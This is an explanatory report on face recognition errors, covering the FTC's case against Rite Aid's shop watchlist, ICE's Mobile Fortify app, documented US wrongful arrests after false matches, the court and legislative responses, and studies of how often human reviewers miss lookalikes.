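The Metropolitan Police counted its ten false alerts and published the number, so critics can argue over them. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the US immigration agency ICE have also used face recognition on the public, but neither published a measured false positive rate. Most of what outsiders know about their errors comes from a regulator, court testimony and journalists.

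### How Rite Aid built its watchlist

Rite Aid put face recognition cameras in some of its shops, mostly in and around large cities such as New York, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. It did not tell customers, and it instructed staff not to tell them. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed a complaint in federal court alleging that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers from false matches (FTC, 2023).

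Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company neither admits nor denies them. Steve Alder, editor of The HIPAA Journal, reports that Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores that it had ended more than three years earlier. Still, much of the evidence is harder to dismiss because it consists of alerts from Rite Aid's own system and outcomes its staff recorded.

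The watchlist held at least tens of thousands of people. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the images indefinitely. Staff used security camera images or took photos with their phones, sometimes of a driving licence or a video monitor. The company's rules on image quality required even lighting, a neutral expression and no glasses, but staff often broke them. One employee told a supplier that most images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst.

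The FTC says that such images made false matches more likely. In the experiment by Cuellar and colleagues, poor images usually made them less likely, but bad lighting was an exception, and many of Rite Aid's images were overexposed or badly lit. Rite Aid's images were also on the watchlist, where the software compared each one with every customer whose face it captured, so a single bad image could cause false matches in many shops. One image carried an instruction to contact the police. On the day it was uploaded, a Rite Aid executive complained to a supplier that it had caused "dozens of false alerts".

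Rite Aid had no accuracy figures for its face recognition system. It asked neither of its two suppliers for evidence of accuracy, and the first supplier's contract disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. Rite Aid ran a pilot before expanding the system but did not measure the pilot's false positives. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

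### Finding false matches without knowing who the customers were

Counting false positives normally requires finding out who the flagged people are. Rite Aid did not require staff to check identity documents. Staff were supposed to call out the name on the watchlist entry, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. The second supplier's system let staff record an outcome for each alert, such as "Bad Match", but they recorded nothing for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. They still logged thousands of false matches in that period.

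The FTC also used geography to find false matches. Over 5,000 alerts occurred more than 100 miles from the shop that had put the person on the watchlist. People travel, so distance alone does not prove an error. Alerts for the same person in two distant cities at nearly the same time are stronger evidence, because at least one of them must be false. The FTC counted over 2,000 alerts that conflicted in this way with another alert for the same watchlist entry. Some of its examples are less conclusive. The entry for one person from Los Angeles produced more than 30 alerts in New York and Philadelphia, each within 24 hours of an alert in California. A flight could explain one of those alerts, but travel is unlikely to explain them all.

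Some entries produced too many alerts. One set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops from Los Angeles to New York. One person would have had to visit a new shop more than once an hour, day and night, to trigger them all. Staff still asked several customers to leave because of matches to this entry.

The complaint describes three other entries in detail:

| Where staff added the image | Alerts by July 2020 | Where the alerts occurred | Outcomes that staff recorded |
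|---|---|---|---|
| The Bronx, New York, May 2020 | over 1,000 | over 99% in or near Los Angeles | for under 3% of alerts, all "Bad Match" |
| Near Seattle, November 2019 | hundreds | over half in or near New York, under 10% in or near Seattle | for a minority of alerts, over three quarters "Bad Match" |
| Norfolk, Virginia, November 2019 | hundreds | mostly Detroit, New York and Philadelphia | for a minority of alerts, over 100 "Bad Match" |

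The Bronx image produced at least 13 alerts a day, nearly 5 per cent of all the system's alerts in that period. Almost all of them must have been false, so this one photograph alone gave Rite Aid a share of false alerts about ten times the Metropolitan Police's overall share in 2024–25.

The total share of alerts that were false was probably much higher, but nobody can calculate it, because a false match close to the shop that added the image creates no contradiction that would reveal it, and staff did not record what happened after most alerts. The FPIR can't be calculated either, because the FTC doesn't say how many customers were scanned. The complaint also doesn't name the suppliers, so readers cannot look up their benchmark scores.

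### Who was flagged and what staff did

In its press release, the FTC said that false positives were more likely in shops in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white. The complaint's evidence for this is indirect. Alerts in those shops were significantly more likely to have low similarity scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. Alerts for watchlist entries with typically feminine names were also significantly more likely to have low scores. The FTC does not say how large these gaps were, and worse cameras or lighting in some shops could have contributed to the gap between areas. The FTC also lists Latino customers among those most likely to be harmed, but it supports this only with the location of the shops and gives no comparison of scores.

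About 80 per cent of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40 per cent of the shops with face recognition were. A shop in any other area was thus about six times as likely to have the system, so customers there would have faced more false matches even if the algorithm had been equally accurate for everyone.

Most watchlist entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant staff should ask the person to leave and call the police if they refused. Alerts usually showed staff both pictures but not the similarity score, so they could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed the threshold. Their training, which was supposed to last an hour or two, mostly covered how to operate the software.

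Staff followed customers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or colleagues, and stopped them from buying medicine. Even when the instructions in an alert were only to observe a customer or offer service, staff recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded observing.

A count of wrongful arrests would leave out some of the people affected by the system's false matches. In one case, it matched a Black woman to a picture that staff described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the mistake. In another, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Her mother told the company that she had missed work because her daughter was so distraught.

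### The tests that the order requires

The order bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years and makes it delete the images it collected, along with any algorithms derived from them. If it later uses any automated biometric system on customers for security, it must test that system beforehand and at least once a year. The tests must:

- reproduce the real conditions of use, including how the company captures images and what its staff do
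- determine how often the system's outputs are inaccurate, using outside evidence such as government identity documents
- identify what causes or contributes to inaccurate outputs
- measure any statistically significant difference in error rates by race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age or disability, alone or in combination.

The order counts a match or an alert as an output, so the second test comes close to measuring the share of alerts that are false. A company could hardly pass it by dividing its errors by all the faces scanned. The test for differences between groups is weaker because, as the London figures showed, a large difference can fail to reach statistical significance when there are few errors.

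Rite Aid would also have to record whether each output was wrong and what staff did because of it. At least once a month, it would have to find and remove any watchlist image linked to two or more wrong outputs. That rule would have led to the removal of the Bronx image, but at 13 alerts a day the image could have set off about 400 alerts before the first review. The company may not use a system without sound scientific evidence that its outputs are likely to be accurate. These duties apply only to Rite Aid, so other retailers can still do what it did unless another rule stops them.

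### Mobile Fortify and the databases behind it

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people who are in the United States unlawfully. Its agents identify people with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which went into use on 20 May 2025. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the news site 404 Media revealed the app a month later, using leaked emails that told officers to use it on people whose identity they did not know.

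DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, a list of AI systems published by ICE's parent department, describes how the app works. An agent photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose software searches government records and returns "possible matches" with biographical details. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports, based on the user manuals, that agents can search records from DHS, the State Department and state law enforcement. A match can show a person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has decided they should be deported.

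According to the manuals, the image bank holds 200 million images. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) cites federal records that put the underlying databases at more than 1.2 billion face images. The two figures may count different things, and a single search may not cover every image. If a search did cover 200 million, the simple formula for database size implies that keeping false matches to 0.3 per cent of searches would require no more than one in 67 billion comparisons between strangers to score above the threshold. The formula tends to overstate the problem, but a search this large would still need a very low rate of false matches per comparison.

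People cannot avoid the risk by refusing the scan, because ICE gives them no opportunity to decline, according to a DHS privacy document quoted in Reason (2025).

### The weight of a match and the Oregon case

ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that its result should outweigh a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. This is hard to reconcile with the inventory, which calls the results possible matches. It is also the opposite of the approach in the Rite Aid order, which uses identity documents to check the software. If agents trust the software over documents, a person it has wrongly matched loses an obvious way to prove the mistake.

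A simpler version for local police reportedly shows officers only an instruction to release the person or contact ICE, according to Just Futures Law (2026), a group that campaigns against such surveillance. This may make checking even harder, because officers who are not shown a name cannot notice that it is wrong.

The best-documented error happened in Oregon, on 15 October 2025 according to the AI Incident Database's *Mobile Fortify*. In testimony obtained by 404 Media, a CBP official said that the app had returned two different names for one woman during an immigration raid, and that both were wrong. Agents had already detained her, so the false matches did not cause the detention, but a wrong name can bring up another person's immigration history. The conflicting names were a sign of error, like Rite Aid's simultaneous alerts in distant cities. If the app had returned the same wrong name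 twice, agents might have taken the second result as confirmation.

Other reports establish less. IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* links a US citizen's detention to a face scan and quotes a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union calling the technology "glitchy". The detention may have been wrong, but nobody can attribute it to a false match without knowing what the app returned.

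The department defends Mobile Fortify by saying that agents in the field have limited information and would otherwise have to consult several separate systems. Avoiding those separate searches is a real benefit, and a quick correct match could also shorten a stop. MeriTalk reports that when lawmakers asked whether anyone had tested the app before agents used it, the department answered that ICE did not own, train, test or evaluate the models. CBP owns and runs them.

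Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* confirmed from the inventory that NEC is the supplier. NEC's algorithms rank near the top of NIST's benchmark, and the Metropolitan Police uses NEC software with very few false alerts. But the London watchlist has about 17,000 images, while Mobile Fortify's image bank is more than 10,000 times larger, and its users photograph people with hand-held phones. ICE's inventory entry gives neither a threshold nor an error rate. A good benchmark score makes it plausible that the app usually works, but is little evidence of how often it misidentifies people in the street. To measure that, the agencies would have to record the true identities of the people they scanned.

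### Where the matter stands in late 2026

In January 2026 the inventory classed Mobile Fortify as "high-impact", a label for systems that can be a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. ICE had been using it for eight months by then but still listed its pre-deployment testing as in progress. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that the agency had also not finished an impact assessment, a system for monitoring harm, a fail-safe or a way for people to appeal. A White House memo required agencies to complete such steps by April or stop using the system.

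FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS updated its inventory in July, months after the deadline, and filled in most of the missing risk sections. The article does not mention Mobile Fortify, so the app's January entry may be out of date, though even a completed form would not be the same as a published error rate.

The privacy review is also in dispute. The privacy organisation EPIC (2025) and other groups objected in a letter that ICE had never carried out a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. The agencies' privacy officers had decided that existing documents were sufficient. Biometric Update reports that Senate Democrats have introduced a bill to bar ICE and CBP from using face recognition, and that a class action in Maine challenges its use against protesters.

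Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, describes a DHS plan to issue the app to local police. Potentially more than a thousand agencies could receive it, according to Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. In October, Kimery (2026), in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*, reported that ICE was linking its enforcement systems and already using 12 AI applications. Court records from Maine show that ICE's data on individuals can be used in border screening, according to Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. A false match that an agent saves to someone's record could therefore affect that person long after the stop.

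Biometric Update reports that under the plan for local police, CBP will keep every photograph, including those of US citizens and those that match nobody. This intrudes on privacy more than London's immediate deletion of non-matches, but it would also give the department much of what it needs to measure false positives. The department would still have to establish who was in a sample of the photographs and publish the results.

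## Wrongful arrests in the United States

Outsiders can follow a false match that leads to an arrest from the search to the release, because an arrest leaves a warrant, a custody record and sometimes a lawsuit. When a shop or an immigration agent acts on a false match, often nobody records what happened next. Much of the evidence about wrongful arrests comes from people who are suing the police. In the Florida and Kentucky cases below, no court has yet decided whether officers broke the law.

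### Robert Williams in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft from a boutique. The Michigan State Police had compared a poor still from the shop's security camera with a database of about 49 million photographs. According to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, the search returned a list of 243 candidate images, and the examiner chose the ninth.

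The algorithm had therefore rated eight other images as more similar to the thief. If the thief was not in the database, all 243 images showed the wrong people, and the search would not count towards the hit rates that vendors advertise. If he was in the database, either the examiner passed over him or the algorithm ranked him too low to appear on the list.

Police then put Williams in a photo lineup, which mixes the suspect's picture with pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. A witness picked him. Jones (2026) recounts in *The Face of Criminality* that after Williams spent a night in custody, officers showed him two stills from the shop's footage, which showed a different man.

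Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* quotes him on the arrest's lasting effect on his family: "My daughters can’t unsee me being handcuffed and put into a police car."

### Angela Lipps in Tennessee and North Dakota

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Police in Fargo had surveillance video of the suspect. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a search with Clearview AI, whose database holds more than 60 billion images collected from websites and social media, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. The search led to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she has never been on an aeroplane.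 Her rank in the search's list of possible matches is not public.

Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months* reports that a detective compared the match with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs. Looking at the same face again is a poor way to tell a lookalike from the culprit, though Fargo's police chief has described his department's further steps as "independent of AI". Nobody from the department contacted Lipps before US Marshals arrested her on 14 July, while she was babysitting four children.

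Lipps spent 163 days in jail, or a little over five months, counting up to 24 December, when a court dismissed the charges. Accounts of her time in jail range from five months to nearly six. She spent the first 108 days in a Tennessee jail, which fits the arrest reports cited in FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, according to which she went to North Dakota at the end of October.

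Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed on Bogus AI* (2026) reports that the woman faced eight counts of theft and misuse of personal information. Her lawyer found bank records showing she was shopping in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles from Fargo, at the time of the frauds. Police first interviewed her on 19 December, and the case collapsed within five days. According to Gall (2026), the jail released her with no way to get home. By then she had lost her home because she could not pay her bills.

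MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the chief apologised in March 2026, a week after his department said it had used the right safeguards. He had just learned that the match came from another department's software, not a state database.

### Robert Dillon in Florida

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf, gives the most detailed account of any of the four cases, though only from his side.

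An officer had used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. The complaint alleges that these photographs, in which the man's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera, were the probe images. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features". According to the complaint, the sergeant did not pass on Dillon's place on the list or the other candidates' scores, so the investigating officer had one name and a number that looked like a probability.

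The complaint does not say which database the sergeant searched. His office uses a Florida system called FACES, which in 2022 held over 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driving licence photographs. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that FACES runs algorithms from Idemia, which leads much of NIST's ranking. If the sergeant used FACES, Idemia's high benchmark scores did not prevent this error, although FACES may have been running an older version of the algorithms.

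The investigating officer had several reasons to doubt the match:

- The restaurant's manager had called the man a regular customer, which was hardly possible for someone living 300 miles away.
- Dillon told the officer by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose.
- Number-plate cameras had recorded neither of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. (This is weak evidence by itself, because a person can travel in someone else's car.)

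According to the complaint, he never requested the restaurant's mobile-order records or older footage of the regular customer, and nobody showed the girl a photograph. Police showed a lineup to the manager, who had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The warrant application cited her choice and the 93 per cent but left out the regular customer, the plate search and Dillon's denial.

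A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. He got out the next day by paying $1,500 and pledging his truck. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. (The complaint says 69, which is a miscount.)

Dillon's arrest harmed him long after his one night in custody. He spent several thousand dollars on a lawyer, could not work for about a month and fell behind on his rent. His mugshot stayed online after prosecutors dropped the case, and it took nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record. People still ask him about the accusation, and he now avoids talking to children in public.

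### Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky

A detective in Florence, Kentucky, was looking for a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. A face search pointed to Alain Vizcay Osorio, and police jailed him. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the arrest took place in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when the man presented the cheque.

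Osorio accuses the detective of relying solely on face recognition and failing to verify his identity. The detective denies wrongdoing. ID Tech's account does not describe the probe image, name the database, or state Osorio's place on the candidate list or how long he was in jail. Williams is the only one of these four people whose place on a candidate list is publicly known, and he was not at the top.

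### How many cases there are

In July 2026 the ACLU put the number of known wrongful arrests at 15. In April, Yu and Wessler had listed 14 people in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. The fifteenth appears to be Jalil Richardson, whose case became public in June. Neither list includes Osorio or Kylese Perryman, whose lawsuit over an arrest the ACLU of Minnesota describes. Adding these two brings the count to at least 17.

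The total changes as old cases come to light. The table shows eight of them.

| Person | Arrest | Time in custody | Delay before the case became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | February 2019 | 10 days | 22 months |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit | July 2019 | 3 days | 12 months |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | January 2020 | about 30 hours | 5 months |
| Kimberlee Williams, for Maryland police | June 2021 | 6 months | 58 months |
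| Christopher Gatlin, St Louis | August 2021 | 17 months | 41 months |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | February 2023 | 11 hours | 6 months |
| Angela Lipps, for Fargo police | July 2025 | 163 days | 8 months |
| Jalil Richardson, for Jacksonville police | not given | nearly 3 months | not given |

At the end of August 2023, six of the 15 cases were publicly known. At least two more people, Gatlin and Kimberlee Williams, had already been wrongfully arrested, but their cases were not yet publicly known. The current count of 2025 arrests is therefore probably incomplete.

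One reason for such delays is that police do not always disclose a search, and a defendant who doesn't know about a search cannot show that it was wrong. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back her name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the identification came from face recognition software, but not who had run it, and told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" the suspect. Yu and Wessler say that police concealed the search from the court when they applied for a warrant. ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns* describes similar concealment in a Cleveland murder case, where police sought a warrant to search a man's home without telling the judge about the face search. The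 issue in that case was the warrant, not a proven false match.

Cases also stay out of view when charges are dropped, because there is no trial that might force police to explain how they found the suspect, and the person cleared may not want publicity. Cases that end in conviction are even harder to classify. In 2015 an analyst in Jacksonville sent detectives the name of Willie Allen Lynch after a poor photograph produced a match with a low score. Lynch said the match was false, but the ACLU says he could not get enough information about the system to challenge it. He is not on the list of wrongful arrests, and the public record doesn't show whether he should be.

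A list of arrests excludes people whom police questioned, searched or watched but did not arrest. Shaun Thompson, whom London police held for half an hour, would not appear on it.

This does not mean that wrongful arrests are common as a share of searches. New York's police made 2,878 arrests following face searches in the first five years of using the technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and only one of the 15 known wrongful arrests is from that city. Most of those 2,878 arrests may well have been of the right person. But the error rate cannot be calculated without knowing the total number of searches, and the small number of known cases is not evidence that the rate is very low.

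### What the racial pattern shows

Most of the 15 people on the list (at least eight) are Black, compared with about 14 per cent of the US population. If everyone in the country were equally likely to be on the list, the probability that at least eight were Black would be less than one in 2,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the known harm has fallen disproportionately on Black people.

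The list cannot show how much of this disparity comes from the software. If ten of the 15 people were Black and two thirds of police searches were for Black suspects, a search for a Black suspect would be no more likely than any other to end in a known wrongful arrest. If only a third of searches were for Black suspects, it would be four times as likely as other searches to end in one. Police do not publish national figures on searches by race, so nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth.

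Even those numbers would leave other explanations open. Police may hold more photographs of Black people relative to their share of the population, which gives a search more Black lookalikes to find. Officers may check some suspects' alibis less carefully than others'. Journalists and lawyers may be more likely to find cases that fit a pattern they already know. Tests by NIST and the National Physical Laboratory found that many algorithms make more false matches for Black people, so algorithms plausibly contribute, but the tests can't establish what caused any particular arrest.

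More white people have recently joined the list, including Lipps and Kimberlee Williams. That does not show that the risks have become equal.

### Careless police or convincing lookalikes

Many people in policing and the biometrics industry blame the officers for these arrests. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office ran the search in Dillon's case, said he would probably kick out anyone who brought him a face recognition hit as grounds for an arrest. In the trade press article *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) faults police for treating candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, when they are only leads.

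The cases strongly support this view. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, while the suspect was not visibly pregnant. Oliver had tattoos covering his arms. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted. In Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. An officer can notice such things without knowing anything about algorithms. These do not look like isolated lapses. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation as showing that officers routinely ignore the rules and arrest the most likely match without investigating first.

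The opposing argument is that a face search creates a problem that ordinary carelessness does not. The algorithm picks people because they look like the suspect, so a wrong match is an innocent person who resembles the culprit, especially if the database is large. A witness or officer who compares the two faces may sincerely believe they show the same person.

A photo lineup is weaker evidence when an algorithm has chosen the suspect for resembling the culprit. Police normally choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers will usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does. The witness may then pick the same wrong person as the algorithm, which appears to confirm the match.

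A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much a suspect's resemblance to the culprit can matter. Suppose the suspect has a 10 per cent chance of being guilty, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 80 per cent of the time. In a fair lineup of six, a witness who always picks someone would choose an innocent suspect one time in six, so being picked would raise the chance of guilt from 10 to about 35 per cent. But if an innocent suspect looks so much like the culprit that the witness would pick him 60 per cent of the time, being picked raises it only to about 13 per cent. The witness is equally honest and confident in both cases.

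According to the ACLU, a witness wrongly picked the person the search had returned from a set of photographs in more than half of the 15 cases. In others, including Lipps's and Kimberlee Williams's, an officer compared the pictures instead. In both situations, the evidence added to the search result was another judgement about the same face.

Both explanations are partly right. Careful officers would have kept most of these people out of jail, because the evidence that cleared them (a bank statement, an alibi or a pregnancy) had little to do with their faces. But without the search, even careless officers would probably not have arrested them. Five of the 15 lived in another state or, in Dillon's case, more than 300 miles from the crime, and nothing connected them to it except a resemblance that only a very large database could have turned up.

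Distance also increased the harm by lengthening detention, so the least plausible suspects were among those held longest. Lipps, Richardson and Kimberlee Williams each spent between nearly three months and six months in jail, partly because they had to wait for transfer to another state.

Many departments already tell officers that a match is only a lead, but this hasn't solved the problem. The Florence and Jacksonville Beach police both had such a policy. Jacksonville Beach told officers to act on "the agency’s own identity determination" but did not explain how to make one, so an officer could reasonably have thought that a lineup was enough. A useful rule has to specify which kinds of evidence count as independent of the face.

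### Rules on lineups and warrants

Detroit has such a rule because Robert Williams sued the city. Under the 2024 settlement, its officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. Detroit police made three of the 15 known wrongful arrests. All three happened before the settlement, after a witness had picked the wrong person from photographs. The list includes no later Detroit case, which is encouraging, but with delays of up to 58 months it is too early to conclude that the rule has worked.

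Indiana intervenes at an earlier stage. Under a law that took effect in 2026, police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. This protects the suspect and also the witness's memory, which can't be restored once the witness has studied and chosen a lookalike's photograph. The law applies to face recognition a principle already in the American Psychological Association's guidelines, which recommend having evidence against a person before putting them in any lineup.

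The Indiana rule would probably have prevented the lineup in Dillon's case, since police had no other evidence against him. It would not have helped Lipps, because no witness picked her from a lineup. A rule that covers only lineups still lets officers confirm a match themselves by looking at the pictures.

Under such rules, a guilty person may go free if police can find no evidence beyond a face search and the victim's recognition, as may happen in some assaults by strangers. The rules still hinder police less than a ban, which more than 20 US jurisdictions have chosen, because police keep the lead and can go on investigating it. In the cases of Osorio and Lipps, police would mostly have needed to check where they were at the time.

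On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled in Osorio's case that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime, ID Tech reports. He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. The detective had argued that Osorio hadn't shown such a violation. The judge found "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio.

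The ruling could make officers more careful, because it exposes them to personal liability for something that department policies merely told them not to do. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet already said that a search result does not establish probable cause. But the judge was only deciding whether the lawsuit could continue. He has not found that the detective did what Osorio alleges, and other courts do not have to follow his ruling.

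Much also depends on what counts as "uncorroborated". In most of the known cases, police could say they had corroboration because a witness had picked the suspect from a lineup. In a brief for Woodruff's lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive. If courts reject that argument, an officer could satisfy the Kentucky ruling by showing a witness the lookalike's photograph.

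## Experiments on whether human checks catch false matches

Police forces and companies often answer concerns about false matches by saying that a person reviews every match. The Home Office defends the UK's national search tool this way, and Facewatch includes a human reviewer in its 99.98 per cent accuracy figure. This safeguard depends on people being able to tell a lookalike from the right person. Researchers have tested that ability in students, passport staff and forensic specialists, with very mixed results.

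### Lineups that include a lookalike

In more than half of the known US wrongful arrests, a witness picked the innocent person a face search had returned. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* reports a July 2026 experiment that recreated this situation with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame.

Each student memorised a man's face and then looked for him in a lineup, repeating this for six men. To learn a face, the student held one photograph of the man and sorted eight others into two piles, four of him and four of other people. Students could not move on until they had sorted the photographs correctly, which usually took one to five minutes. After a short break, they saw six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the man.

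Five of the photographs showed fillers who looked moderately like him. The sixth showed either the man himself or a lookalike, the stranger whom the ArcFace algorithm ranked most similar to him in a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The lookalike stood in for an innocent suspect whom police find by searching a database that does not contain the culprit.

| Sixth photograph | Picked the sixth photograph | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
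|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

When the man was absent from the lineup, the correct response was to pick nobody. Students did so in only 37.5 per cent of lineups with a lookalike from the largest database, and they picked that lookalike more than twice as often as lookalikes from the smaller databases.

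Only a pick of the suspect, here the lookalike, can lead to an arrest, so a lineup's fairness depends on how often students picked him compared with the average filler. They picked him about 1.3 times as often with the two smaller databases and 2.4 times as often with the largest.

The evidence on confidence is weaker, and does not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that larger databases make people more confident in their wrong identifications. On a scale of 1 to 10, students who wrongly picked someone rated their confidence at 5.8 on average with the 500-image database, 5.4 with 5,000 images and 6.2 with 24,000. The largest database differed significantly from the middle one, but not from the smallest. These averages also include picks of fillers, which made up two thirds of the wrong picks with the largest database.

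The increase in picks of the lookalike was statistically significant, but it depends on very few faces. The experiment used eight target men, only six of them with the largest database. The six lookalikes from that database each appeared in about 17 lineups, so one or two unusually convincing faces could account for much of the increase. Students also picked fillers somewhat more often with the largest database, even though the researchers did not choose the fillers from it. This may be due to chance or to the researchers replacing two of the target men partway through.

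All the targets were Black men, and all the witnesses were students who had just studied several clear photographs. A real witness may have only glimpsed the culprit, perhaps under stress and weeks earlier, which would make the task harder. But a real witness also knows that a wrong pick could send someone to prison, so they might be more cautious.

Real databases are also far larger. The one Michigan police searched in Robert Williams's case held about 49 million images, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest in the experiment. The researchers expect a stronger effect at that scale, and they are probably right because a larger database contains closer lookalikes. The experiment can't show how much stronger the effect would be.

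### Trained staff and candidate lists

Before a witness sees a lineup, someone has usually chosen the suspect from a candidate list. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested this step on staff of the Australian Passport Office, who check such lists to catch people applying under a false name. The lists came from an older version of the Cognitec software that UK police use. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photos and returned photos of the eight strangers who looked most similar. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one stranger's photo with an earlier photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or say that the applicant was not there.

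Passport officers who check these lists as part of their daily work were right 48.1 per cent of the time, and untrained participants 47.6 per cent. Anyone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50 per cent but never caught a fraud. Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1 per cent. They missed the right person about as often as everyone else, but were less likely to pick a wrong one. David White, the lead researcher, wrote in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) that the average person chooses the wrong face from such a list 40 per cent of the time.

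The test was in some ways harder than police work. A third of the applicants were children, and the adults' two photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average. But passport photographs are much clearer than most stills from security cameras.

Better software may make the reviewer's task harder. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared older and newer algorithms, and people reviewing the newer ones' lists were less likely to find the right person and less likely to notice when he was absent, according to the summary in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. A good algorithm fills the list with strangers who look like the probe. It also puts the right person on the list more often, so this is not a reason to keep bad software. But a force that upgrades its software can't assume its reviewers will catch the same share of false matches as before.

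Longer lists also cause more errors. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 images produced more false alarms and fewer correct picks than shorter lists, among both novices and experienced reviewers. Correct answers usually came quickly, and people who did not find a match soon tended to guess. But the right person may rank too low to appear on a short list, especially if the probe image is blurred.

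An officer responding to a live alert has the different task of comparing one image with a person in the street. The closest evidence comes from *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), in which passport officers compared people with the photographs on their identity cards. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else.

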